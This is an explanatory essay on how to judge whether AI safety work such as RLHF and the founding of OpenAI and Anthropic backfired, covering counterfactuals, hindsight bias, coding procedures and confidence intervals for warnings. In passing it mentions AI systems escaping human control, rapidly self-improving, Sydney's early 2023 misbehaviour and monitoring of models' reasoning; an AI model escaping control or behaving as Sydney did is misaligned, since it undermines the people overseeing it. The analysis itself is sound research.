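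Ngo's account of DeepMind fits the same pattern. Geoffrey Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, where he helped start Gopher, its first large language model, in 2020. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". At all three laboratories, the people who would have replaced one group of alignment researchers were other alignment researchers.

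Whether an action backfired depends on whose action is being judged. Suppose three teams would each have finished a usable chatbot within four months of one another, while an outsider would have needed three years (invented numbers). If only the first team quits, the chatbot arrives at most four months later, but if all three quit, it takes about three years. Each researcher can then truthfully say she was replaceable, even though the group was not. Christiano's work on RLHF and the alignment community's work on RLHF are therefore two different cases to judge.

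The replacement argument removes benefits along with harms. One critic told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for making AI more powerful. Christiano replied that most research has an effect only because it does something sooner and in a different way, and that any harm then has to be weighed against the good. His reply is fair, but in making it he gives up the claim that replacement removes the harm. Three years later, a reader of Ngo compared some of these arguments to accounting fraud, because people take credit for the good effects of their work and assume that the bad effects would have happened anyway.

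*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to an earlier post in Ngo's series, quotes his term for a related habit, "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that helping it along does little harm, and become one of its main causes.

### How much sooner, and was that bad?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT did as much harm as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. He thought it ignored replacement, and that it would be better to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how long.

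Habryka and Christiano turned out to have different totals in mind. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally, and put it at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to a total that size.

They then estimated how much sooner ChatGPT would bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people. Christiano said one to four weeks. Habryka said eight to sixteen, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Their views had started out very far apart, but these estimates differed by a factor of four to eight.

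These guesses are for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. On Christiano's view, the share would be smaller than his one to four weeks, because he thought OpenAI could have launched much the same product without RLHF. Converting any of these numbers into a change in risk requires judging how much a few weeks of delay would matter, and the two sides disagree even about whether the delay would be good or bad.

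Christiano has argued that some acceleration makes AI safer by using up an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that would otherwise allow a sudden jump later. He wrote that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, then noticed their mistake and rushed to catch up. Faster progress early would mean slower, less abrupt progress later, when the systems are dangerous.

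Ngo thinks people can use this argument to excuse nearly anything. One person speeds up algorithms on the assumption that chips will be the limit later, another speeds up investment in chips on the assumption that the limit will be something else, and eventually nothing is left to slow progress down. He adds that many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without new hardware. If that can happen, a shortage of chips wouldn't have made AI development much safer.

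A reader replied that Ngo had misread the argument. Everyone agreed that acceleration would bring the dangerous period closer, the reader said, but the claim was that it would also make the period longer. To use invented numbers, suppose AI reaches a dangerous level in 2030 instead of 2032, and the world has half as many chips in 2030 as it would in 2032. Going from dangerous to overwhelming might then take twelve months instead of six. The same would hold for software improving itself, because it would run on fewer chips. Whether six extra months near the danger outweigh two lost years beforehand depends on when safety work is most productive.

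Another reader accepted this in principle but doubted the timing. Investment in chips looked likely to grow fastest in the next two or three years, just when AI might start improving itself, so this reader thought any attempt to use up the overhang had come at about the worst moment. The overhang argument is coherent, but it depends on forecasts that nobody has checked. Anyone who relies on it to judge whether RLHF backfired should give a probability well away from 0% and 100%.

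### The founding of the three laboratories

The same disputes recur, with larger stakes, over DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three laboratories that concern about AI risk helped to create. Shane Legg had given talks warning about AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to build the larger models GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in part that researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values before they could align one. He later left to lead Anthropic. According to Ngo, Amodei's early racing for OpenAI did much to create the problem that Anthropic says it exists to solve.

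Ngo also describes how the race spread. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to GPT-1 and even GPT-2, because they expected AGI to come from agents acting in simulated worlds. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's account in *The Infinity Machine*, in which Irving's arrival from OpenAI was the deciding factor in DeepMind's turn toward language models. As Ngo reads Anthropic's first paper, the company created a general-purpose assistant so that there would be something to align, and described this as tackling alignment directly.

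Ngo has already revised some of this account. He originally blamed Amodei for publishing OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve as they grow and alerted other researchers to what was coming. A reader replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that, according to a well-placed source, Amodei had opposed publication. Ngo still had doubts about this but withdrew his claim. A participant's history of a case is valuable, but people who saw other parts of the events still need to check it.

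The usual reply to Ngo is that the world would have been worse if people worried about AI risk had stayed out of AI work. One reader argued that if they had all stayed out fifteen years ago, Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, though with slower and less focused progress. But when AI became dangerous, nobody running a major laboratory would be warning about extinction, and those who were would look like outsiders. Another reader guessed that the safety community had brought powerful AI forward by two to four years at most.

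Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, made a more specific version of this reply. He told Ngo that he would change his career if past alignment research had made things worse, and he agreed that it had made AI more profitable. But he could easily imagine a worse present. He said that today's systems could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't, that many of them reason in ordinary language that people can monitor, and that they are somewhat useful for safety research. He thought the decision to build AI out of language models probably contributed a lot to this. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck.

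Marks and Ngo cannot settle this by pointing to how models behave now. Marks would have to show that the results would have been worse if other people had built AI differently, and Ngo would have to show that the same good luck would have come without the safety community's help.

Readers who are glad that Anthropic exists make a similar argument. One of them, responding to Ngo's earlier post, granted that Anthropic had sped up capabilities, but thought the world had gained more good alignment research than any other frontier company would have done, and a leading laboratory that would probably support efforts to pause. A critic of Anthropic answered that most of its staff work on capabilities, and that if they had refused to, there might now be many more independent safety organisations and larger safety teams at other companies.

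Even a decision to hold back is hard to judge. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. Ngo gives the company credit for that. Two of his readers were less sure, because an earlier release might have given Anthropic the public profile and political influence that went to OpenAI. One of them would have preferred Anthropic to go first. They all want AI to go well and agree about what happened, but one sees the decision as a safety measure and another sees it as a possible backfire.

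### Which alternative to compare with

The defender and the critic of Anthropic imagine different alternatives. "Without Anthropic" could mean that the founders stayed at OpenAI, that they started a safety organisation which built no frontier models, or that nobody had ever worried about AI risk. The table uses invented numbers and sets the actual risk at 20%.

| What happens instead of founding Anthropic (invented) | Risk | Effect of the founding |
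|---|---|---|
| The founders stay at OpenAI | 22% | −2 points |
| The founders start a safety organisation that builds no frontier models | 17% | +3 points |
| No safety community ever exists | 26% | −6 points |

With these numbers, the founding helped in the first and third rows and backfired in the second. Backfire is defined by comparison with what would have happened without the action, so the correct row is the one that matches what the founders would really have done next, rather than the best thing they could have done. If they would have stayed at OpenAI, the second row describes a missed opportunity, which may be a fair criticism of them but isn't a backfire. The third row removes the entire safety community, so it can't show the effect of Anthropic in particular.

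One of Ngo's readers made this point with an analogy. Farm animals might be better off today if every effective altruist had worked on their behalf, instead of some working on the long-term future. But it would be odd to conclude from this that effective altruism had made things worse for animals.

When nobody knows what the founders would have done, a scorer can give each alternative a probability and take the weighted average of the effects. If staying at OpenAI was 70% likely and starting a safety organisation 30%, the average is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3, or −0.5 points. At 50% each it is +0.5, so the sign of the average depends on a guess about what a few people would have done in 2021.

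### Process tracing

Political scientists often study events that happened only once, such as a revolution or the outbreak of a war. In process tracing, one of their methods, they write down the steps by which a cause would have produced the outcome and look for evidence at each step. They then use the likelihood ratio again, asking how much more likely each piece of evidence would be under one history than under its rival.

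Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a project backfired, or odds of 1 to 1. She then finds a document that is twice as likely to exist if the project backfired as if it didn't. Her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Even a shocking document would leave her at 50% if it were equally likely to exist either way.

Some evidence can rule out a causal explanation but can barely support one. For example, if RLHF caused ChatGPT's success, OpenAI must have used RLHF in ChatGPT. It did, but this adds little support for the theory, because OpenAI might well have used it even if RLHF contributed nothing. Political scientists call this a hoop test. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would strongly support the theory if found, such as a 2021 memo in which managers shelved a chatbot as unsellable until RLHF was ready. Failing to find such a memo would prove little, since most companies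 don't write down everything they decide.

The table applies the method to one step in the RLHF dispute, the claim that nobody outside the safety community would have built such a chatbot within a year of ChatGPT. The evidence is real, but the ratios are invented. The starting probability is 50%.

| Evidence | How much likelier if the claim is true (invented) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
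| Hassabis expected RLHF to fail | 1.5 times | 60% |
| No independent laboratory had an RLHF pipeline when ChatGPT launched | 2 times | 75% |
| ChatGPT's team leader was already a reinforcement learning specialist | 0.67 times | 67% |

Anyone who disagrees with the result can now point to the ratio they think is wrong. For example, a defender of Christiano might argue that a laboratory could have had a private pipeline, which would bring the second ratio closer to 1. The table also double counts some evidence. If Hassabis's doubts explain why DeepMind had no pipeline of its own earlier, the second item partly repeats the first and should count for less.

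Much of Ngo's argument concerns motives. He thinks people at the laboratories chose convenient arguments because they wanted money, prestige or a sense of importance, and he notes that the first version of Christiano's defence of RLHF didn't mention ChatGPT. He would like the community to assume by default that anyone who relies on a hard-to-check counterfactual is rationalising. That may be a sensible rule about whom to trust, but self-serving motives are weak evidence of backfire. People can also use self-serving arguments to justify work that turns out well, so such arguments would be nearly as common if the work had helped as if it had backfired.

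A verdict also has to combine the steps. Suppose RLHF backfired only if it contributed substantially to ChatGPT (90%), nobody would soon have replaced it (67%), and the resulting acceleration raised the risk (60%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 36%. Proving the contribution beyond doubt would raise the total only to 40%, while becoming 90% sure that acceleration was harmful would raise it to 54%. Most of the evidence about RLHF concerns its contribution, where more certainty makes the least difference.

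The result is a probability and can stay one, because scoring a warning doesn't require a yes or no answer for every disputed case.

### Verdicts have dates

A verdict can change because people learn more about the past or because the action continues to have effects, and both have happened in the cases above. Sydney's behaviour in early 2023 gave Habryka an argument that nobody had when ChatGPT launched. One of Ngo's readers, who had found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now counts recent events as reasonable evidence against it.

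More evidence arrived after Ngo published. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the laboratories and for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed. This is close to what Anthropic's defenders had predicted, and is probably more likely if founding a safety-minded laboratory was a good idea than if it wasn't.

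Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought there was a 60% chance that founding Anthropic had backfired, and judged the September calls 1.5 times as likely if it hadn't backfired as if it had. Her estimate would fall to 50%, because her odds of 1.5 to 1 would become even. Someone who shares Ngo's view that people trust Anthropic too much might think a struggling or cynical company would have made the same calls, and stay at 60%.

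The calls by the heads of two leading laboratories for a slower pace also support the other side, because they support the view that the current pace is dangerous and so that speeding AI up did harm. The same statement can make it more likely that acceleration raised the risk and less likely that founding Anthropic did.

The value of a call to slow down also depends on whether anyone does. If the laboratories coordinate and use the time well, the founding of Anthropic will look better in 2028 than it did in early 2026. If the calls lead nowhere, or give the laboratories an excuse to continue, the update from 60% to 50% will have been premature. One of Ngo's readers, who thought when OpenAI was founded that it was probably a mistake, expects to stay unsure about the effects of early and public AI development until "somewhere between AGI and ASI" (ASI is AI far beyond human ability).

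Waiting that long would leave nothing to score. A scorer can instead date each verdict, as epidemiologists do when they report survival after one year and after five, and keep the old verdicts when adding new ones. Someone can later revise a verdict such as "45% likely to have backfired, judged in October 2026." Dating verdicts also makes comparisons between cases fairer, since a grant from 2015 has had eleven years to go wrong, compared with one year for a grant from 2025.

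## Checking that the warning applied before the outcome was known

A verdict decides which column of the two-by-two table a case goes in, and the row depends on whether the warning would have flagged the action given what people knew at the time. The row is hard to judge fairly afterwards, because anyone who knows a project went badly can easily see how the warning applied to it.

### Hindsight bias

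Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of what came before. In the first of three experiments, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. Each of these four groups read a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false.

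Students who read no report gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than students who had read no report, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. In one version of the experiment, the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats was rated 5.8 by students told the British had won and 4.1 by those told the Gurkhas had won. Someone scoring a backfire warning similarly has to decide which facts about a project were important enough for the warning to apply.

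Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without the report, but their probability estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't seen a report, and their estimates were 8.7 points higher. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their predictions after the trips. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. A researcher who recalls in 2026 that she doubted a project in 2015 may therefore be mistaken, even if she is sincere.

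Later work also finds hindsight bias but suggests that its size varies. The latest general meta-analysis appears to be *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004). It pooled 95 earlier studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. *Age differences in hindsight bias* (Groß and Pachur, 2019) is newer but covers only nine studies comparing younger and older adults.

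Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025 on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Two failures don't outweigh 95 studies, but they are a reason for scorers not to subtract a fixed 10 points.

A modest hindsight bias can distort a score because it can raise the hit rate and lower the false alarm rate. In an invented example, 10 actions backfired, 10 did not, and a worthless warning applied to five of each. If hindsight leads a scorer to count the warning as applying to two more of the backfires and two fewer of the other actions, the hit rate becomes 70% and the false alarm rate 30%. The likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 2.3, which makes the warning look better than the blood test for prostate cancer.

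### Issued warnings and rules nobody applied

A rule can correctly flag a project even if nobody issued a warning about it. Suppose that in 2018 a foundation funded a proposal that promised to make chatbots more useful. The rule "this work also makes AI more useful" covers that proposal whether or not anyone said so in 2018. A funder who wants to apply the rule to next year's grants needs to know how it would have sorted the old proposals.

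Whether someone actually spoke up matters more for blame. Giroux, Coburn and colleagues note in *Hindsight bias and law* (2016) that courts often have to decide what a defendant should have foreseen when they already know that harm followed. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023), tested how knowing the outcome affects such judgments in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. When an action led to harm rather than a neutral result, people thought the harm had been more probable beforehand and were more willing to judge the person negligent.

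Counting only issued warnings would not test the rule by itself, because people warn about projects that catch their attention and use whatever else they know about those projects. A project may have received no warning because nobody looked at it.

People may also see a risk and keep quiet about it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo can name only a few public discussions from before ChatGPT of whether the alignment community should challenge AI companies. He strongly downvoted one of the critical posts when he first read it, and he thinks he did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. The lack of a dated warning is therefore weak evidence that nobody saw the risk.

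If a case can count as a hit even when nobody issued a warning, someone can write a warning rule today that fits every known disaster, especially after trying many rules on the same cases. Documents dated before the outcome was known help because they show which rules people had already thought of.

### Three dated warnings

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an "attention hazard" as a risk that comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. In his example, officials discussing biological defence talk mostly about viral attacks, and an enemy may conclude that viruses make especially promising weapons. Bostrom also said that efforts to think about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) might do more harm than good, though he added that one likes to believe they help on balance. He did not estimate how common such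 harms are.

This warning is very broad as a prediction about AI safety. It specifies no organisation or date, and its example involves an enemy looking for a weapon, whereas OpenAI's founders said they wanted to benefit humanity. Bostrom's definition would still cover public writing about powerful AI, including his own 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But it would also cover nearly every other book, talk and article about AI's dangers.

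The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) was much more specific in *Should AI Be Open?*, where he objected to OpenAI's plan to share its research widely. He thought the plan made most sense if AI improved gradually, because the main worry would then be who controlled it. His objection depended on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to overwhelmingly capable very quickly. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February.

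No hard takeoff has happened so far, so Alexander's condition has not been met. Critics of OpenAI now complain mainly that it set off a commercial race, a different harm from the one he described. OpenAI also became much less open. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, discussed the hard-takeoff argument in an early 2016 email and wrote that it would make sense to share less as powerful AI came closer. If people change a plan because of a warning, the harm may never happen, and the warning can look like a false alarm. A scorer should therefore judge the plan as it stood when the warning appeared, and record any later change.

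Alexander published his essay on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI announced its founding and long before anyone could know the outcome. It was too late to influence the decision to start the company, but it could still have influenced later decisions about what to publish.

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) is closest to what critics say today. Hoffman argued that OpenAI had become a credible close competitor to DeepMind, and that an arms race made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. He also warned that publishing OpenAI's results would make it easier to create more competitors, some less committed to safety.

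His first claim partly described the present, because OpenAI was already a competitor when he wrote. The second was a prediction, and only part of it matches what happened. Anthropic became another close competitor, but its founders were former OpenAI employees who had no need to learn from published results, and they left partly out of concern for safety. Whether the warning counts as correct depends on whether we read it as "more competitors will appear" or "publication will create careless competitors". It also depends on the disputed verdict about OpenAI's founding.

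These three documents are not independent warnings. Hoffman recommended Alexander's essay and a later paper by Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), and Alexander referred his readers to *Superintelligence*. If their shared concern about openness was mistaken, all three were wrong.

### Unknown risks and misjudged ones

In a July 2026 exchange with DiGiovanni, West argued that the reversals DiGiovanni cited came from people misjudging known risks, and pointed out that Bostrom had named the attention hazard in 2011. He guessed that most people who did early work to raise awareness of AI risk had been unsure whether it would help or harm. He also thought that effective altruists had learned a lot about how large various risks were but had found few wholly new kinds of risk.

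DiGiovanni called their awareness of the risk coarse because it left out the particular steps, and he thought this was arguably why they underweighted it. This is compatible with his remark in *Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* that people already knew about nearly all the mechanisms he had collected.

For a scorer, the dispute is about how the warning was worded. Someone with coarse awareness might have written "publicity about powerful AI can make things worse", while someone with fine awareness might have written "publicity that persuades wealthy technologists that AI is near will lead them to start rival laboratories". The table shows both warnings applied to 20 invented awareness-raising projects, 4 of which backfired.

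| Wording (all numbers invented) | Backfires marked | Harmless projects marked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 1.1 |
| Fine | 1 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 4 |
| Coarse for backfires, fine for the rest | 4 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 16 |

If West is right that people knew about a risk, the coarse warning counts as a hit. But it also counts as a false alarm for nearly every harmless project, because the same vague worry applied to those. The fine warning is much more informative when it flags a project, but it misses three of the four backfires.

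The last row shows a mistake people easily make in conversation. When they discuss a disaster, they say everyone knew publicity could backfire, but they forget that the same worry applied to dozens of harmless talks and articles. This mistake gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 16, which neither wording justifies.

If a harm arose in a way that nobody had even roughly imagined, no warning at the time covered it. DiGiovanni thinks such harms are a reason to expect more. A scorer can record them as misses without taking a position on that argument, as long as the list of cases includes them.

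### Warnings that cover nearly everything

The breadth of a warning matters even more for remarks by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in an October 2025 interview that DiGiovanni quotes. Karnofsky said that most things that touch policy move power toward the centre or away from it, and "therefore have a high chance of being negative". He added that most work on AI affects policy somehow, even alignment research, because governments will respond to how solvable the problem looks.

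A rule that marks any project that could affect policy would mark almost every project. Its hit rate would be close to 100%, but if its false alarm rate were 95%, its likelihood ratio could be at most 100/95, or about 1.05. With a hypothetical base rate of 20%, a mark would raise the probability that a project backfires to about 21%.

Karnofsky could still be right. His claim that there is a high chance that most work is negative is about the base rate, and he wasn't proposing a way to sort good projects from bad ones. A base rate of 50% would be alarming news for every funder, but it wouldn't help any of them choose between two grants.

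A narrower version would have to name the risk and the direction. In another interview that DiGiovanni quotes, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner said that some people worried about AI catastrophe would prefer only a few AI companies, since a small group is easier to coordinate and regulate. She also thought that small, very powerful groups have historically been bad for everyone else. "This policy leaves fewer companies in control" applies to only some policies, and it can serve as a warning about abuse of power. It would be a poor warning about AI systems escaping human control, because fewer companies might reduce that risk.

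### A coding procedure

Social scientists use the word *coding* for sorting documents into categories by written rules. The following procedure adapts it to backfire warnings.

1. **Freeze the wording.** Write down the warning, with a few borderline examples and how to treat them, before looking at any cases. The same wording has to apply to projects that turned out well and to projects that turned out badly. This stops people from changing the rule later, but it doesn't remove hindsight. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, tested whether researchers who registered their predictions in advance showed less of the bias, and found no relationship.

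2. **Collect documents from before the decision.** For a grant, these would be the proposal and the funder's notes. Someone other than the coders should gather the same kinds of document for every case, because a thick file of criticism would give away which projects became notorious. Dates need care. Bostrom's openness paper appeared in a journal in 2017, but O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) had already quoted it in May of the previous year.

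3. **Hide the outcome.** Remove names and anything written later. Simply telling coders to be careful is not enough. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. After each case, ask the coders whether they recognised it, then calculate the score with and without the recognised cases.

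4. **Use two coders.** They should work separately and settle disagreements only after recording their first answers.

5. **Add the verdicts last.** The people who judge whether an action backfired should not see the marks, since knowing that a warning applied could make them readier to find harm.

The third step works for obscure research grants but not for famous cases. Any coder who knows enough to understand a description of OpenAI's founding would recognise it. Hindsight will always have some influence on the scores for such cases, so it is better to report them separately from grants that coders could judge blind.

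Coders can agree often by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Suppose two coders judge 40 invented projects:

| | Second coder marks | Second coder does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
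| First coder does not mark | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 30 of the 40 projects, or 75%. The first coder marks 50% of projects and the second marks 55%, so by chance they would both mark 27.5% and both leave 22.5% unmarked, which gives an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5, usually described as moderate agreement. Disagreement on a quarter of the projects suggests that the wording needs work.

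Coders can agree on most cases and still have a kappa near zero when a warning is very broad. Suppose each coder marks the warning as applying to 38 of the 40 projects, but the two projects they leave out are different. They agree on 90% of cases, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. The coders may have been careful, but their marks contain almost no information about which projects differ from the rest.

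Two coders who both remember how a project ended can agree perfectly because they share the same hindsight, so a high kappa doesn't show that they are right.

### Language models as blind coders

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, called its training cut-off. In principle, a model with a cut-off before the outcome could apply the warning to the old documents without any information about what happened. It could also code thousands of grants for little money.

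Researchers who test models as forecasters have tried something similar with backtests, which ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. The main danger is leakage, where information from after the supposed date of the forecast reaches the model. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models could recall economic figures from their training period even when told to use only earlier information. The models were also good at working out which company a text described when its name was hidden, so a scorer may not be able to disguise a well-known case by deleting the names.

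Using a model with an early training cut-off keeps the outcome from influencing its answers only if the outcome doesn't leak in some other way. If the model can search the web, even a date-limited search may return pages that were edited after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this and other ways backtests can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a scorer asks only about projects that later became controversial, a model might guess that something went wrong.

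To judge whether the warning applied to the founding of OpenAI without knowing the outcome, a model would need a training cut-off before December 2015. No model from that time could make this judgment, so someone would have to train a new one entirely on older text. Agreement between two copies of it would still be weak evidence that they were right, because they would share the same training and probably make the same mistakes. Human coders would therefore still have to check a sample.

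Models are more promising for decisions funders are making now. A funder can have a current model and two people apply a frozen warning to this year's proposals, then record the dated answers. Nobody yet knows how those projects will turn out, so the outcome can't influence the people's answers or the model's.

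## What a handful of cases can and cannot show

Suppose everyone agrees about which past projects backfired, and coders who didn't know the outcomes agree about which ones the warning marked. With only 11 projects, the warning's accuracy would still be very uncertain. The counts in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Backfired | Did not backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the warning | 4 | 3 |
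| Unmarked | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

The hit rate is 4/5, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 3/6, or 50%. Both figures are exact for these 11 projects, but a funder assessing the next project needs the warning's rates over a long run of similar projects. With only five backfires in the sample, one more miss would have lowered the hit rate to 60%.

### Intervals for the two rates

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the counts. For the hit rate, the 95% interval from the Clopper-Pearson method runs from 28% to 99.5%. If the warning's true hit rate were 28%, it would mark four or more out of five backfires only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 99.5%, it would mark four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives 12% to 88% for the false alarm rate.

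The 95% means that if many scorers each collected five similar backfires and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true hit rate. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 28% and 99.5%, though people often confuse the two, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The method assumes that the cases are independent, and related cases would leave even more uncertainty.

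A common shortcut assumes that the error follows a bell curve and puts the same margin on either side of the estimate. For 4 out of 5, it gives an interval of 45% to 115%, though the true rate can't exceed 100%. For 5 out of 5, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that five cases leave no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues tested the shortcut on 80,000 simulated sets of exam results for language models, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they were less reliable with fewer questions.

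Clopper-Pearson, by contrast, gives wider intervals than most situations need because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, as Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is somewhat narrower. It puts the hit rate between 38% and 96%, so the warning could still miss most backfires or catch nearly all of them.

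### An interval for the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6. Its confidence interval has to combine the uncertainty in both rates. Simel, Samsa and Matchar (1991), in *Likelihood ratios with confidence*, showed how to calculate such intervals for medical tests. The usual method, set out in the online textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests*, uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit.

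1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio: ln 1.6 = 0.470.
2. Calculate the standard error, which measures how much that logarithm would typically vary from sample to sample. It is the square root of (1/hits − 1/backfires + 1/false alarms − 1/other cases). Here that is √(1/4 − 1/5 + 1/3 − 1/6) = √0.217 = 0.465.
3. Multiply the standard error by 1.96, the usual factor for 95%: 0.465 × 1.96 = 0.912.
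4. Subtract this from the logarithm and add it: −0.442 and 1.382.
5. Convert both numbers back from logarithms: 0.64 and 4.0.

The interval runs from 0.64 to 4.0, so the data are consistent with both a warning that carries no information (a ratio of 1) and one that is quite useful (a ratio of 4). With an invented base rate of 20%, a marked project would have a 14% chance of backfiring if the true ratio were 0.64 and a 50% chance if it were 4.

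A comparison with chance leads to a similar conclusion. The warning marked seven of the 11 projects. Seven projects picked at random would include at least four of the five backfires 35% of the time.

The logarithm method is an approximation, and statisticians have proposed many others. *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 of them, in which the method that performed best added 0.5 to each observed count. That method gives about 0.63 to 4.1 for the invented example, so choosing it over the logarithm method makes little difference here.

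Step 2 also shows why a long list of cases may not help much. The smallest counts contribute most of the error, since 1/3 and 1/4 are much larger than 1/100. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, give an example with 292 patients, about half of whom had obstructive airway disease. Of the patients with the disease, 42 were heavy smokers, compared with only 2 of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 83, almost entirely because so few patients without the disease were heavy smokers. A scorer with hundreds of harmless projects and five backfires would have a similar problem.

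### Starting from a prior

A funder may prefer to know how probable each hit rate is. For that, she needs a *prior*, the probabilities she assigns to the possible hit rates before seeing any cases. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

The beta-binomial model makes the updating easy. It describes her beliefs with a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Each hit adds one to the first number and each miss adds one to the second, so four hits and one miss give Beta(5,2). The mean of a beta distribution is the first number divided by the sum of both, here 5/7, or 71%. The middle 95% of the curve, called a credible interval, runs from 36% to 96%. If the prior is reasonable, there is a 95% probability that the hit rate lies inside this interval, which is what people often wrongly take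 a confidence interval to mean.

The prior lowers the mean from 80% to 71%. As Thulin explains, the prior's two numbers can be read as extra successes and failures added to the data. A uniform prior adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which is a lot compared with five real cases. The next table gives the mean hit rate under four priors, first for the five cases and then for an invented set of 50 cases with the same 80% hit rate.

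| Prior, as imaginary cases | Mean after 4 of 5 | Mean after 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a hit, half a miss | 75% | 79% |
| 1 hit, 1 miss (uniform) | 71% | 79% |
| 5 hits, 5 misses | 60% | 75% |
| 2 hits, 8 misses | 40% | 70% |

The four priors give means that range from 40% to 75% with five cases, but fall within ten points of one another with 50. Two people with the same five cases can therefore disagree about whether the warning catches most backfires. Evidence from other fields might justify one of the stronger priors, but five cases are too few to show which prior is right.

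The warning is informative in the intended direction if its hit rate is higher than its false alarm rate. With a uniform prior on the false alarm rate, three marks in six cases give a Beta(4,4) posterior. The probability that the hit rate is higher is then 82%, up from 50% under the priors alone. So the record is weak evidence for the warning, even though the interval for the likelihood ratio includes 1.

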